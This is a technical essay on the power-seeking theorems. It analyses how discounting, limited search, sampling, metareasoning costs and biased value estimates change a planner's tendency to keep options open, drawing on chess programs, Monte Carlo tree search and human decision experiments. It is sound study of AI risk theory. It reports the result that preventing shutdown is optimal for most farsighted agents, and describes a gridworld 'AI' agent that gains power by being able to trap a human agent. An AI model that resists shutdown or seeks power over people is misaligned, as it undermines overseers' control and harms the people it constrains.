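A planning horizon can be short for two reasons. An agent with a low discount factor may plan perfectly but give little weight to later rewards, so it makes no mistake by its own standards when it gives up options. An agent that searches to a fixed depth may value later rewards highly but leave out any beyond that depth. Designers also shorten horizons on purpose when their model of the world is poor, but that is a problem of model error. On the fork, discounting and fixed-depth search lead to nearly the same formula.

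### How the tendency fades with distance

Write each state's name for its reward, and let $M$ be the larger of R1 and R2. An agent that goes left collects L at every step, and one that goes right collects J once and then $M$. If the planner puts a share $w$ of its total weight on the steps after J, it goes right when

$$(1-w)\,J+w\,M>L.$$

L is uniform, so the probability of this is the average of the left-hand side, which is $(1-w)/2+2w/3=1/2+w/6$. With discount factor $\gamma$, the steps after J carry a share $w=\gamma$, and the probability of going right is $1/2+\gamma/6$. An undiscounted search to depth $D$ counts $D$ steps, of which $D-1$ come after J, so the probability is $2/3-1/(6D)$. This probability is 1/2 with one step of lookahead, 0.58 with two and 0.65 with ten.

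If the junction is further away, so that the agent reaches it after $k$ steps through states with independent rewards (J is the last of them), the share of weight beyond the junction falls to $\gamma^k$ and the probability of going right becomes $1/2+\gamma^k/6$. For a search limited to depth $D$, this probability is $2/3-k/(6D)$ if $D$ is greater than $k$, and 1/2 otherwise.

| Planner | $k=1$ | $k=5$ | $k=20$ |
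|---|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.5$ | 0.583 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.650 | 0.598 | 0.520 |
| $\gamma=0.99$ | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.636 |
| Depth 10 | 0.650 | 0.583 | 0.500 |
| Depth 100 | 0.665 | 0.658 | 0.633 |

Extra options don't make up for distance. With a huge number of final states beyond the junction, a perfectly patient planner almost always goes right, but at $\gamma=0.9$ and $k=20$ the probability of going right rises only from 0.52 to 0.56. For an agent that searches to depth 20 or less, the probability stays at 1/2 whatever lies beyond the junction. If such an agent happens to go right and plans again on the way, it will pick the better final state once it gets close enough, even though the options didn't affect its choice at the fork.

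The gradual rise with depth depends on adding up rewards along the way. In their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, Turner and Tadepalli instead consider an agent that maximises the reward of the screen at step 1,000. On the fork, an agent that cares only about step $T$ goes right with probability 1/2 when $T\le k$ and 2/3 when $T>k$. The horizon affects that agent's choice only by determining which outcomes it can reach at step $T$.

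With uniform rewards, the probability of going right never falls below 1/2, which makes a short horizon look more neutral than it is. Suppose instead that nine states in ten have rewards spread evenly between 0.99 and 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $k=20$, the route to the junction has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one state with reward 0. Even if that state is the last on the route, the loss outweighs anything the planner could gain from a better final state. The planner therefore goes right for only about 16 per cent of goals. A sufficiently patient planner goes right for about two-thirds of the same goals, so impatience reverses the tendency in this case.

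### What this means for the 2021 theorems

Theorem 6.13 concerns planners that maximise average reward, which no finite delay reduces. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a post since superseded by the revised version of an earlier one, gives a consequence. If an agent will be shut down unless it acts, preventing the shutdown is optimal for most infinitely farsighted agents "no matter how complex the preventative action". On the fork, such an agent goes right with probability 2/3 even if the junction is a thousand steps away. At $\gamma=0.99$ and the same distance, the probability exceeds 1/2 by less than one part in ten thousand.

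Proposition 6.9 holds at every $\gamma$ when the two branches match exactly, but it gives no lower bound on the size of the advantage. With uniform rewards, on the fork where the waiting state K comes before L, the probability of going right is 0.617 at $\gamma=0.5$, 0.518 at $\gamma=0.1$, and 1/2 at $\gamma=0$.

Turner and colleagues prove that POWER changes continuously as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so for a given distribution of goals, an action that strictly seeks more POWER at $\gamma=1$ also does so for $\gamma$ close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding question about the probability of being optimal to future work. For uniform rewards on the fork, this probability is $1/2+\gamma/6$, which rises smoothly to 2/3. Counting over every orbit is harder, as a related conjecture about computing time illustrates.

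### Does the tendency appear after finite time?

Many planning methods approach the best choice gradually. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli consider a sequence of decision procedures $p_t$ that converges, for each goal, to a procedure $p$. They conjecture that if $p$ favours the larger set by at least $n$ to one in every orbit, then, "under rather mild conditions", every $p_t$ after some time $T$ does too.

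Their example is value iteration, which keeps a table with one estimated value for each state. Each sweep replaces every estimate with the state's reward plus the discounted value of the best next state. If the table starts at zero and there is no discounting, comparing L with J after $D$ sweeps is the same as searching to depth $D$. The fork can therefore serve as a test, with $n=2$ in the limit. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 0, 0.6, 0.9 and 1 to L, J, R1 and R2.

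| Depth | Favour right | Tied | Favour left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 2 | 10 | 0 | 14 |
| 3 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| 4 | 12 | 2 | 10 |
| 5 to 9 | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 14 | 2 | 8 |
| 11 or more | 16 | 0 | 8 |

The two-to-one ratio appears after finite time, but not steadily. Looking two steps ahead instead of one makes more goals favour left, because the planner now counts R1 and R2 but still gives a low reward at J half the weight.

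The depth at which this happens depends on the goal. Suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1 and any two differ by at least $\delta$. The better final state then gains at least $\delta$ per step over the other branch, while the reward at J can shift the total by at most 1. Any depth above $1/\delta$ therefore gives the same choice as infinite depth. In the table, $\delta=0.1$, and the counts settle at depth 11.

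However, no single depth works for every goal. At depth 100, the rewards 0, 0.995, 0.99999 and 1 again favour left in 14 of 24 assignments, and rewards with the same effect exist for any other depth. Replacing $1/D$ with $1-\gamma$ gives the same result for discounting, so some orbits on the fork favour left for any $\gamma$ below 1. The conjecture requires one $T$ for all orbits, so on the fork its mild conditions would have to rule out goals with rewards arbitrarily close together. For example, if rewards must be distinct multiples of 0.01, depth 101 is enough for every goal.

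Turner and Tadepalli hoped that such a result would also show that a random starting table eventually stops mattering. With discounting, it soon does, because the influence of the starting values is multiplied by $\gamma$ on each sweep and falls to about half a per cent after 50 sweeps at $\gamma=0.9$. But those sweeps converge to the best policy for $\gamma=0.9$, not for a patient agent. If the junction is 20 steps away, the probability of going right is still 0.52 even with unlimited computing time.

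### The horizon effect in game programs

Chess programs are the best-known examples of search that stops too early. A classical program examines sequences of moves to some depth and then applies a static evaluation function, a formula that scores the final position without searching further. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) argued that the most successful programs of the day could not reach master level by extending this design. He gave the name "horizon effect" to the unpredictable errors that arise when the static evaluation interacts with the rule for ending the search.

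ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* retells an example from Berliner's doctoral thesis in which Black's pawns are bound to capture a white bishop. A program that looks three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side) finds a line in which the bishop retreats, a pawn attacks it and the bishop takes that pawn. The search ends there, with White apparently a pawn ahead and the bishop still on the board.

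Programs can make this worse by trying to delay a loss. Tony Marsland's definition, reproduced on the Chess Programming Wiki, describes delaying moves that push an inevitable loss of material past the maximum search depth. In an example from UC Irvine's course notes *ICS 180A, Spring 1997*, a program about to lose a knight gives up one pawn after another to postpone the capture. It ends up losing the knight as well as pawns that together were worth more than the knight.

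This kind of delay can look like keeping options open. Suppose every final state on the fork has a penalty drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, while the states on the way to the junction have none. A patient planner goes right for two-thirds of goals, as usual. A planner whose search ends at or before the junction always goes right, because L's penalty falls within its horizon and those of R1 and R2 don't. A short horizon strengthens the tendency here, but the number of final states on the right doesn't matter, since the planner would go right just as reliably if that side led to a single bad one.

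The effect also works in the other direction. Etzioni and Parks's lecture slides, *Chess*, point out that a program may miss a good move because the benefit comes too late. This corresponds to the fork with uniform rewards, where a shallow planner has no reason to head for the junction.

Deeper search doesn't always improve the move, either. ChessBase's *Darkness on the Horizon (2)* describes an old program that took an hour and a half to find the correct first move of a chess study. It chose the move only because it pushed an unwelcome pawn promotion beyond the program's search horizon, and after a full night's search it switched back to a losing move. The fork's count at depth 2 shows a similar setback on a much smaller scale. Modern programs can search 30 to 40 half-moves deep and solve the study in a second or two.

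One common remedy is quiescence search, which continues past the normal depth until no captures or other violent moves remain. It helps with exchanges of pieces, but it doesn't show what a player could do with a good position twenty moves later.

### Counting moves instead of searching

Early designers of game programs accounted for such possibilities with less computation by including the number of available moves, which chess programmers call mobility, in the static evaluation. Claude Shannon's 1950 outline of a chess program adds a tenth of a pawn to a side's score for each legal move it has beyond its opponent's total. In Othello, mobility is often a better guide in the middle of the game than the number of discs, because a player short of safe moves may have to give up a corner. Counting moves doesn't identify which of them will be useful, but a position with more moves is more likely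 to contain a good one, and checking each would take a deeper search.

The same method works on the fork. Let a one-step planner compare L with J, but add a bonus $c$ to J because J has two moves and L has only one. With uniform rewards and $c$ between 0 and 1, it goes right with probability

$$1-\frac{(1-c)^2}{2}.$$

A bonus of 0.18 raises this from 1/2 to 2/3, the same as for the patient planner, but the two planners often go right for different goals. They make the same choice for 71 per cent of goals, up from 67 per cent without the bonus. Agreement peaks at 72 per cent with a bonus of about 0.37, which makes the shallow planner go right for 80 per cent of goals. Tuning the bonus to match the patient planner's choices therefore gives the shallow planner a stronger preference for options than the patient planner has. The bonus partly compensates for a separate error, the shallow planner's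 use of J's own reward. If the shallow planner ignores that reward and values J at J's POWER of 2/3, it goes right for two-thirds of goals and agrees with the patient planner on 80 per cent.

A mobility term can therefore make a program seek options for their own sake, which the theorems about perfect planners don't predict. It counts two terrible moves as generously as two excellent ones. Because it usually compares one side's moves with the other's, it also rewards a program for restricting its opponent. (Chess programs that evaluate positions with random numbers can favour mobility too, but that effect comes from errors in value estimates.)

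### How POWER changes with the discount factor

Mobility is closely related to POWER for an extremely impatient agent. As $\gamma$ approaches 0, the POWER of a state approaches the average of the best reward one step away. With independent uniform rewards and $N$ states to choose from, that average is $N/(N+1)$, which depends only on the number of available moves. At higher discount factors, more distant options also affect POWER. On the fork with a distant junction, the first state on the right has a POWER of $1/2+\gamma^{k-1}/6$, so when $\gamma$ is low, only states close to J have much of an advantage.

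Harris reports experiments on this in the first part of a 2022 series of posts written with Simon Suo. They drew rewards independently and uniformly for the cells of small grids, found optimal policies by value iteration, and averaged the results to get the POWER of each cell. In a maze of 31 cells with $\gamma=0.01$, junctions had the most POWER, corridors less and dead ends the least, and all the junctions scored about the same. The formula for $\gamma$ near 0 ranks them similarly, giving 4/5 for a cell with three neighbours, 3/4 in a corridor and 2/3 at a dead end, counting the option to stay put. At $\gamma=0.99$, the cells with the most POWER were near the centre of the maze, from which every cell is within seven steps. A junction at least ten steps from one corner now scored lower than these, although it had scored just as well at $\gamma=0.01$. On an irregular grid of 220 cells, raising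 $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.99 also shifted the highest POWER from local junctions to central positions.

Harris's conclusion that POWER concentrates in fewer states as the horizon lengthens is true of the relative pattern, but the absolute differences become small. An agent in such a maze can undo each move, so the bound that Turner and colleagues proved for reversible steps applies. At $\gamma=0.99$, the POWER of neighbouring cells differs by at most 0.01. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the POWER of every cell approaches 31/32, because a patient agent can get to the best cell from anywhere. The animated map hides this shrinkage because it rescales its colours to the range of values in each frame.

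A state's POWER can fall as the discount factor $\gamma$ rises, contrary to a footnote's claim that it always rises because far-sighted planners consider more options. Turner and colleagues give a counterexample in which the agent can either stay in a state or alternate between it and a neighbouring state where it can't remain. The first state's POWER is $(2/3+\gamma/2)/(1+\gamma)$, which falls from 2/3 towards 7/12 as $\gamma$ rises from 0 towards 1. An impatient agent cares only about the first visit to the neighbour, while a patient one takes into account that it can be there only every other step.

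In *Instrumental convergence*, a later part of the series, Harris and Suo (2022) add a second agent. They first train an agent that represents a human, then hold its policies fixed while the second agent, which represents a powerful AI, learns to respond to them. The two agents have independent goals. They then calculate each agent's POWER at every pair of positions in the maze and measure the correlation. A negative correlation means that positions good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

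| | $\gamma=0.1$ | $\gamma=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|
| Agents may share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents may not share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

A longer horizon therefore doesn't increase conflict in general. It weakens the negative correlation when the agents can pass through each other and leaves it unchanged when they can't. A longer horizon also changes the effect of forbidding shared cells. Impatient agents both lose moves when they stand next to each other, so both do better apart. At $\gamma=0.99$, the AI agent has the most POWER where it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. In a reply to a reader, Harris explains that the AI agent has more POWER when it is free to block the corridor than when it is blocking it, because standing at the entrance limits its options.

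Harris and Suo noticed signs of this blocking option appearing fairly abruptly above $\gamma=0.9$, but they call this anecdotal and don't show the data. On the fork, a planner with a single goal also changes its choice abruptly, at the discount factor where $(1-\gamma)J+\gamma M$ equals L. The average over uniform goals changes smoothly because different goals have different switching points. A jump in POWER in the maze would require many goals to switch at about the same discount factor, and without the data we can't distinguish that from a steep but gradual rise.

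## Options the planner cannot find or afford to examine

A longer horizon helps only if the planner can work out what lies within it. Even a patient planner that looks past J may miss most of the options there, because J has too many exits to check or because the planner doesn't know which actions open them. Such options raise a state's optimal value without benefiting the agent in that state.

### POWER for agents that plan badly

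Turner and colleagues give the example of a lottery. Some policy has you pick the winning ticket, so POWER, which assumes optimal play, credits you with the jackpot. It would be odd to say that you have the power to win. An appendix to the 2021 paper therefore defines a version of POWER for agents with limits. It describes an agent by a function, pol, that takes a reward function and a discount factor and returns a policy, informally the best one the agent knows about. Suboptimal POWER is then

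$$\text{POWER}^{\text{pol}}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\lim_{\gamma^*\to\gamma}(1-\gamma^*)\,V_R^{\text{pol}(R,\gamma)}(s',\gamma^*)\Big].$$

The formula averages over goals $R$ from $\mathcal D$, the policy's action at $s$, and the next state $s'$. The limit extends the formula to $\gamma=1$. If pol always returns an optimal policy, the result is ordinary POWER.

The appendix illustrates the definition with an agent that has $10^{10^{10}}$ actions. At the start, half of them lead to a left state and half to a right state. From the left state, half the actions lead to outcome 1 and half to outcome 2. From the right state, one action leads to outcome 3, another to outcome 4, and all the others to outcome 5. An agent that experiments at random will soon see outcomes 1, 2 and 5, but it has no realistic chance of finding 3 or 4.

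Turner and colleagues compare a planner that acts at random, one that knows everything except how to reach outcomes 3 and 4, and one that plans perfectly. For a patient agent, POWER at the start is the average value of one draw from the reward distribution for the random planner, of the best of three draws for the second planner, and of the best of five for the perfect planner. The table gives these values for uniform rewards, along with POWER at the left and right states and the probability of going right.

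| Planner | POWER at start | At left state | At right state | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Partly informed | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Optimal | 5/6 | 2/3 | 3/4 | 3/5 |

The right state has more outcomes, but the partly informed agent can use only one of them, while it can use both on the left. It should therefore prefer the left. This doesn't depend on uniform rewards. For any five distinct rewards, the best of the three outcomes it can use (1, 2 and 5) is on the left in two-thirds of the possible assignments, so the agent should prefer the left for twice as many goals as the right. A perfect planner on the same map favours the right by three to two.

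The preference changes as the agent learns, even though its goals stay the same. Suppose the action set is large but searchable, and the agent has tried a fraction $q$ of the actions at the right state, and so has found each of the two rare exits with probability $q$. It then goes right with probability $1/3+q/3-q^2/15$, which reaches 1/2 only when $q$ is about 0.56. The agent is therefore still more likely to go left after trying half of the actions, but more likely to go right once it has tried them all.

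The appendix has no theorem to go with the definition. A theorem would have to restrict pol, since the definition allows any function, including one that ignores the goal or pursues its opposite.

### Sampling what lies behind the junction

If the right branch of the fork leads to $N$ final states instead of two, a planner that can't check them all has to estimate J from a sample. How the planner uses the sample matters as much as the sample's size.

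One method that takes little computation is the random rollout, in which the planner imagines going to J, continues with random moves and notes the reward at the end. If the planner values J at the average of its rollouts, it goes right with probability 1/2, whatever $N$ is. Because L is uniform, that probability equals the average estimate of J, which is 1/2 for any number of rollouts. Adding final states makes the estimate less variable but doesn't raise its average.

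A planner that examines $k$ distinct final states and assigns J the value of the best one goes right with probability $k/(k+1)$, because L and the $k$ sampled states are equally likely to be the best. With full search, the probability is $N/(N+1)$.

| Valuation of J | $N=2$ | $N=10$ | $N=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of rollouts | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Best of 2 sampled states | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
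| Best of 5 (or all, if fewer) | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Full search | 0.667 | 0.909 | 0.999 |

The even split for rollouts depends on the rewards being uniformly distributed. Suppose again that nine states in ten have rewards between 0.99 and 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. The average reward behind a large junction is then about 0.9, so the rollout planner goes right only when L has a reward of 0, which happens for one goal in ten. If instead one state in ten has a reward near 1 and the rest have rewards near 0, it goes right for nine goals in ten. Full search goes right almost every time in both cases. The rollout planner's choice therefore depends on the skew of the rewards, not on the number of options.

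Branch size also stops affecting a best-of-$k$ planner's choice if it samples each branch equally and both contain more outcomes than it can check. If the left branch leads to 10 final states and the right to 1,000, a planner that samples five from each goes right half the time. The retargetable best-of-$k$ rule, which draws from all the outcomes together, would go right 99 per cent of the time. An agent that samples each branch equally therefore ignores most of the difference in size used in the theorems.

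### Tree search

Monte Carlo tree search starts out with averages and gradually moves towards the best option. Its standard form, UCT, dates from a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. The program stores a visit count and an average result for every position in a growing tree, and repeats four steps:

1. Starting from the current position, it moves down the tree, at each point taking the action with the highest value of $\bar x_a+c\sqrt{\ln n/n_a}$. Here $\bar x_a$ is the action's average result so far, $n_a$ is the number of times the program has tried it, $n$ is the number of visits to the position, and $c$ sets how much the program explores. Untried actions come first.
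2. When it reaches a position with an untried action, it tries that action and adds the resulting position to the tree.
3. From there it plays random moves to the end, as in a rollout.
4. It adds the result to the average of every position it passed through.

When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits or the best average. Actions that do well get more visits, so they count more in the average of the position above them. With enough time, that average approaches the value of the best action.

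On a fork with 1,000 final states, "enough time" means well over 1,000 simulations. With only 100, every visit to J reaches a final state the program has not tried, so J's average comes from a small random sample and the program goes right about half the time. A planner that took the best of 50 such samples would go right 98 per cent of the time. In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe (2021) similarly criticise tree search in general because in the long run it samples every available action, which scales badly when there are very many.

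Averaging random rollouts makes a planner undervalue J when it will make the choice there itself, but overvalue J when an opponent will. If the opponent picks the final state that is worst for the agent, going right yields the lowest of $N$ rewards, and a perfect planner goes right with probability $1/(N+1)$. With nine final states, a perfect planner goes right for one goal in ten, while a planner that averages random rollouts still goes right for half of all goals.

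Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2010), in *On Adversarial Search Spaces and Sampling-Based Planning*, studied this danger in chess. They call a position a trap if a player has just made a move that lets the opponent force a win, and a trap's level is the depth of that forced win. Minimax search, which assumes that each side picks its best move, finds a level-$k$ trap by looking $k+1$ half-moves ahead. They found that such traps are fairly common, with a shallow one a single move away in roughly 12 per cent of positions 47 half-moves into grandmaster games, and in as many as 15 per cent at the same stage of partly random games. They consider abrupt losses of this kind highly unlikely in Go, where territory decides the result.

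They then gave UCT about as much search effort as minimax needs to find the trap. On a scale from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win), the move into the trap should score close to −1. The scores below come from one board for each level.

| Trap level | UCT's preferred move | Move into the trap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.083 | −0.250 |
| 3 | 0.020 | −0.012 |
| 5 | −0.056 | −0.066 |
| 7 | 0.011 | 0.004 |

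UCT does rank the losing move lower each time, but at levels 5 and 7 the gap is tiny. More time didn't reliably help. When Ramanujan and colleagues started UCT inside the trap and allowed it ten times the effort of minimax, it identified the level-3 trap but still scored the level-5 trap above −0.15. In the level-5 trap, it spent nearly 70 per cent of its time on positions deeper than the forced win, following lines that looked promising. It found the level-7 trap in some runs and missed it in others.

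These tests used plain UCT. Later programs such as AlphaZero guide a similar search with a trained neural network instead of random playouts, and play chess far better than any human. Performance also depends on the game. Ramanujan and Selman report in *Trade-Offs in Sampling-Based Adversarial Planning* that UCT and minimax both play Mancala well with little enhancement.

### When further thought isn't worth its cost

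So far the size of the sample has been a fixed limit. An agent can also choose to stop looking because looking takes time it could use for something else. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald treated this as a decision problem of its own in *Do the Right Thing* (1991). They regard a computation as an action whose value is the improvement it is expected to make to the agent's choice:

$$\text{value of computation}=\mathbb{E}[\text{value of the action chosen afterwards}]-\text{value of the action preferred now}-\text{cost}.$$

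Liu (1999) notes in *Rational Metareasoning*, a summary of a book chapter, that computing is pointless when the time it takes outweighs the gain or when the result couldn't change what the agent does.

On the fork, let the agent know L's reward and pay a cost $c$, on the same scale as the rewards, each time it examines a final state on the right. Let there be an unlimited supply of these. If the best reward it has found so far is $b$, and $b$ is at least 1/2, one more look improves on it by

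$$\int_b^1(x-b)\,dx=\frac{(1-b)^2}{2}$$

on average. Looking pays as long as this exceeds $c$, which means as long as $b$ is below $1-\sqrt{2c}$. If L is already above that threshold, the agent goes left without examining anything. Otherwise it keeps looking until it finds a final state above the threshold, and goes right. The probability of going right is therefore $1-\sqrt{2c}$. At $c=0.005$ this is 0.9, and when the agent does search, it examines ten states on average. At $c=0.02$ the figures are 0.8 and five states. Once $c$ exceeds 1/8, the agent never looks. It treats an unexamined state as worth its average of 1/2 and goes right for half of all goals.

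When examining options takes effort, even an infinite number of them gives an agent only a limited incentive to keep them open, and most of that incentive comes from the first few. An agent with a good enough fallback has no reason to examine the options it would be giving up.

Applying the rule takes computation too, and working out the best sequence of computations can be harder than the original problem. Russell and Wefald therefore simplify, for example by valuing each computation as if the agent would act immediately after it. This shortcut gives the right answer on the fork, but it fails if finding a final state and evaluating it are separate computations. Finding a state can't change the agent's choice by itself, so the shortcut assigns it no value. The agent then never begins the search, however little computation the two steps take, and ends up at 1/2 again.

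### Many options or a closer look at a few

The best-of-$k$ planner learned a state's exact reward from one look. If looks are noisy, a planner with a small budget also has to decide how to divide it. Many options with one look each give breadth, and a few options with many looks each give depth. Moreno-Bote, Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2020), in *Heuristics and optimal solutions to the breadth–depth dilemma*, worked out the best division for an agent that must commit its whole budget before seeing any results. Every option has an unknown probability of success. The agent has $C$ trials to distribute, sees which of them succeed, and picks the option with the highest estimated probability. If all success probabilities are equally likely in advance and the agent gives $m$ trials to each of $M$ options, the option it picks has an average success probability of

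$$U=1-\frac{\sum_{s=0}^{m}(s+1)^M}{(m+1)^M(m+2)}.$$

An agent with up to about five trials should use each one on a different option. With more trials, the best policy changes sharply, and the number of options worth sampling grows only with the square root of the number of trials. An agent with 100 trials should test ten options ten times each rather than 100 options once each.

Testing more options once each has limited benefit because a single trial can't separate good options from very good ones. Every option that succeeds gets the same estimated success rate, 2/3, so an agent that tests a hundred options this way ends up with about fifty tied for the highest estimate.

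These results apply directly to the fork. Suppose each final state's reward is its success probability, and the agent knows L's reward and compares it with its best estimate on the right. Since L's reward is uniformly distributed, the agent goes right with probability $U$.

| Trials | Best even division | Probability of going right | With one trial per option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 options, 1 trial each | 0.65 | 0.65 |
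| 10 | 5 options, 2 trials each | 0.72 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 10 options, 10 trials each | 0.87 | 0.67 |

With exact information about 100 final states, the agent would go right 99 per cent of the time. (The estimates here allow for luck in the trials. A planner that takes its noisy results at face value goes right more often, for a different reason.)

The division also depends on how common good options are. Moreno-Bote and colleagues find that the switch away from breadth comes at about three trials when most options are good and at about ten when most are bad. An agent that gets feedback along the way does better to test many options first and then concentrate on the promising ones, although the square-root rule without feedback is less than 9 per cent worse. The numbers vary with the model. In *Optimal allocation of finite sampling capacity in accumulator models* (2021), the agent divides a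 fixed amount of observation time instead of counting trials. At small capacity, its best policy is to sample exactly five options, whatever it expects of them in advance.

In *Deep imagination is a close to optimal policy for planning*, Moreno-Bote and Mastrogiuseppe extend the analysis to trees, where every choice leads to further choices. Each state in their model has a positive or negative reward, set so that an unexamined path is worth zero on average, and the agent again allocates its whole budget of samples at once. It usually does best to examine only about two actions at each point and use the remaining samples to look further ahead. Examining more actions is better than looking further ahead only when the budget is small and good states are rare, and then only slightly. The best number of actions to examine exceeds two mostly when fewer than one state in ten is good or the budget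 is below ten samples.

For such a planner, the arrangement of the options matters more than their number. Suppose sixteen final states lie to the right of the fork. If they all branch directly from J, a planner that examines two actions at each point sees only two of them and goes right with probability 2/3. If J is instead the first of four successive two-way choices, the planner sees all sixteen and goes right with probability 0.94, provided it has enough computation to examine the thirty states beyond J. A planner that searches fully goes right with probability 0.94 in both cases.

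### People who pay to keep doors open

*Fluctuations in Sequential Many-Alternative Decisions Reveal Strategies Beyond Immediate Reward Maximisation* cites evidence that people come close to these optimal policies, adjusting how widely they search based on their budget and how common good options are. They do worse when an option is about to disappear.

Shin and Ariely (2004), in *Keeping Doors Open*, had people play a computer game with three doors, each leading to a room. Clicking inside a room paid a small random amount of money, while clicking on another door moved the player there and paid nothing. Players had a fixed number of clicks, so every move meant one fewer payment. All three doors stayed available for some players, but for the others, each click shrank the doors to the two other rooms by a fifteenth of their original width. One click on a shrinking door restored it, and a door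 left alone for 15 clicks disappeared permanently.

In the first experiment, 157 people had 100 clicks each, and all three rooms paid an average of 3 cents per click, though with different spreads. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times on average, and the rest switched 7.5 times. Compared with picking any room and staying there, the first group gave up 14 per cent of their earnings and the second group 8 per cent. The switching could have been sensible exploration, since nobody had told the players that the rooms paid the same on average.

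The second experiment tested that explanation with 105 people. Some got a full practice round, and others learned in advance that all the rooms had the same average. Both kinds of information reduced switching somewhat, but neither removed the effect of the threat that doors would vanish. Players whose doors could vanish gave up on their first room after about 27 clicks, compared with 10 for the others. They were also more likely to visit a room for a single click and go straight back, even though such visits are costly and reveal very little.

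Charging for the switch didn't remove the effect either. In the third experiment, some players lost 3 cents per move on top of the lost click. Across players with and without this fee, those with vanishing doors switched 13.3 times and those with permanent doors 5.4 times. The paper says that the fee doubled the cost of moving, but the payoffs it lists for this experiment average 10 cents per click, so the increase was closer to 30 per cent.

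The last experiment tested why people do this. The rooms now paid 2.5, 3 and 3.5 cents on average, so some doors were worse than others. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time for a known fee of 0, 6 or 30 cents. If people keep doors open because they want flexibility, they should stop paying to protect a door they can recover for free.

| Condition | Average number of switches |
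|---|---|
| Doors stay | 6.1 |
| Doors vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Doors vanish, free to restore | 10.4 |
| Doors vanish, 6 cents to restore | 13.0 |
| Doors vanish, 30 cents to restore | 12.1 |

Players who could restore doors for free still switched far more than players whose doors stayed, although both groups had the same rooms available throughout. Shin and Ariely conclude that people are mainly avoiding the unpleasantness of watching an option disappear, and that wanting more choices plays a smaller part. The comparison between these two groups supports that conclusion well. They also argue that players ignored the size of the fee, but the evidence for this is weaker because the three groups that could restore doors had only 58 people in total, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

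Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014), in *Foraging for Alternatives*, repeated the basic result with 63 students, who switched 8.9 times under threat of losing a room and 5.5 times without it. They dispute that the behaviour is irrational. Each participant played in three imaginary casinos and heard a rumour about whether each casino's machines paid less, more or the same the longer they were used. The rumours were false, but people acted on them sensibly. The threat had its largest effect where they expected their current machine to pay less over time, because they would then need an alternative. Neth and colleagues suggest that a habit of protecting alternatives may be useful outside the laboratory, where options are seldom guaranteed not to get worse.

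That is a plausible account of where the habit comes from, and it explains why telling people the averages doesn't remove it. It doesn't explain why players who could restore any door for free still paid to keep doors open. Expecting your current room to get worse is a reason to want another one available, but those players had no need to pay for that unless they distrusted the button.

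## Errors in value estimates

If a planner tests 100 options once each and treats each result as the option's true success rate, it estimates a rate of 1 for every option that succeeds. An estimate that allows for luck would be 2/3. On the fork, the planner then goes right for almost every goal, including the third of goals in which L is worth more than 2/3. Each trial is an unbiased measure of the option it tests, but the planner overestimates because it selects the best results and takes them as accurate. With more options, it has more lucky results to select from.

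### The bias from taking the highest estimate

Suppose that a junction offers $m$ actions that are all worth the same, and that the planner's estimate of each one is off by an independent error, uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$. The planner values the junction at the highest of the estimates. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest of $m$ uniform draws averages $m/(m+1)$, so the highest error averages

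$$2\varepsilon\,\frac{m}{m+1}-\varepsilon=\varepsilon\,\frac{m-1}{m+1}.$$

This bias is zero for a single action and approaches $\varepsilon$ as the number of actions grows. Thrun and Schwartz (1993) derived it in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning* for Q-learning, which learns a value for every action in every state. After each step, Q-learning replaces the value of the action just taken with the reward received plus $\gamma$ times the highest value in the next state. A neural network that stores these values generalises between states and makes errors. Taking the highest value turns errors that average zero into an overestimate, and one update passes on $\gamma$ times this bias to the value of the action just taken.

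Suppose L is worth 0.7 for certain and every final state on the right is worth 0.6. A perfect planner always goes left. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, a planner that acts on its estimates without correcting them usually goes right once the junction has enough options.

| Options at J | Average estimate of J | Goes right, L known exactly | Goes right, same error on L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
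| 2 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| 9 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

Each time the planner goes right, it gives up 0.1 for a choice between equally good outcomes. Perfect planners in the 2021 theorems keep options open because one option may be better than the others, but this planner does so even when no option is better.

The bias is largest when the actions are equally good. It disappears when the best action is so far ahead that its range of error doesn't overlap with that of any other action. Thrun and Schwartz therefore expected the bias to be large in fine-grained navigation, where many movements are about equally useful, and small in games with few good moves. The bias also depends on the errors being independent, and Thrun and Schwartz point out that they generally are not. If all the options at J share the same error, taking the highest estimate adds no bias.

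Averaging over random goals hides most of this effect. If the three final states of the fork have independent uniform rewards, and the planner's estimates of them have independent errors of the same size, each state is equally likely to have the highest estimate. The probability of going right is therefore 2/3 however large the errors are, and the errors change only which goals send the planner right. If the planner knows L exactly and errs only about R1 and R2, the probability rises, but with $\varepsilon=0.3$ it rises from 2/3 to only 0.68. With nine final states on the right, it rises from 0.90 to 0.93. Errors matter most at junctions where many options have similar values, which independent uniform rewards seldom produce.

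### Errors that build up over many steps

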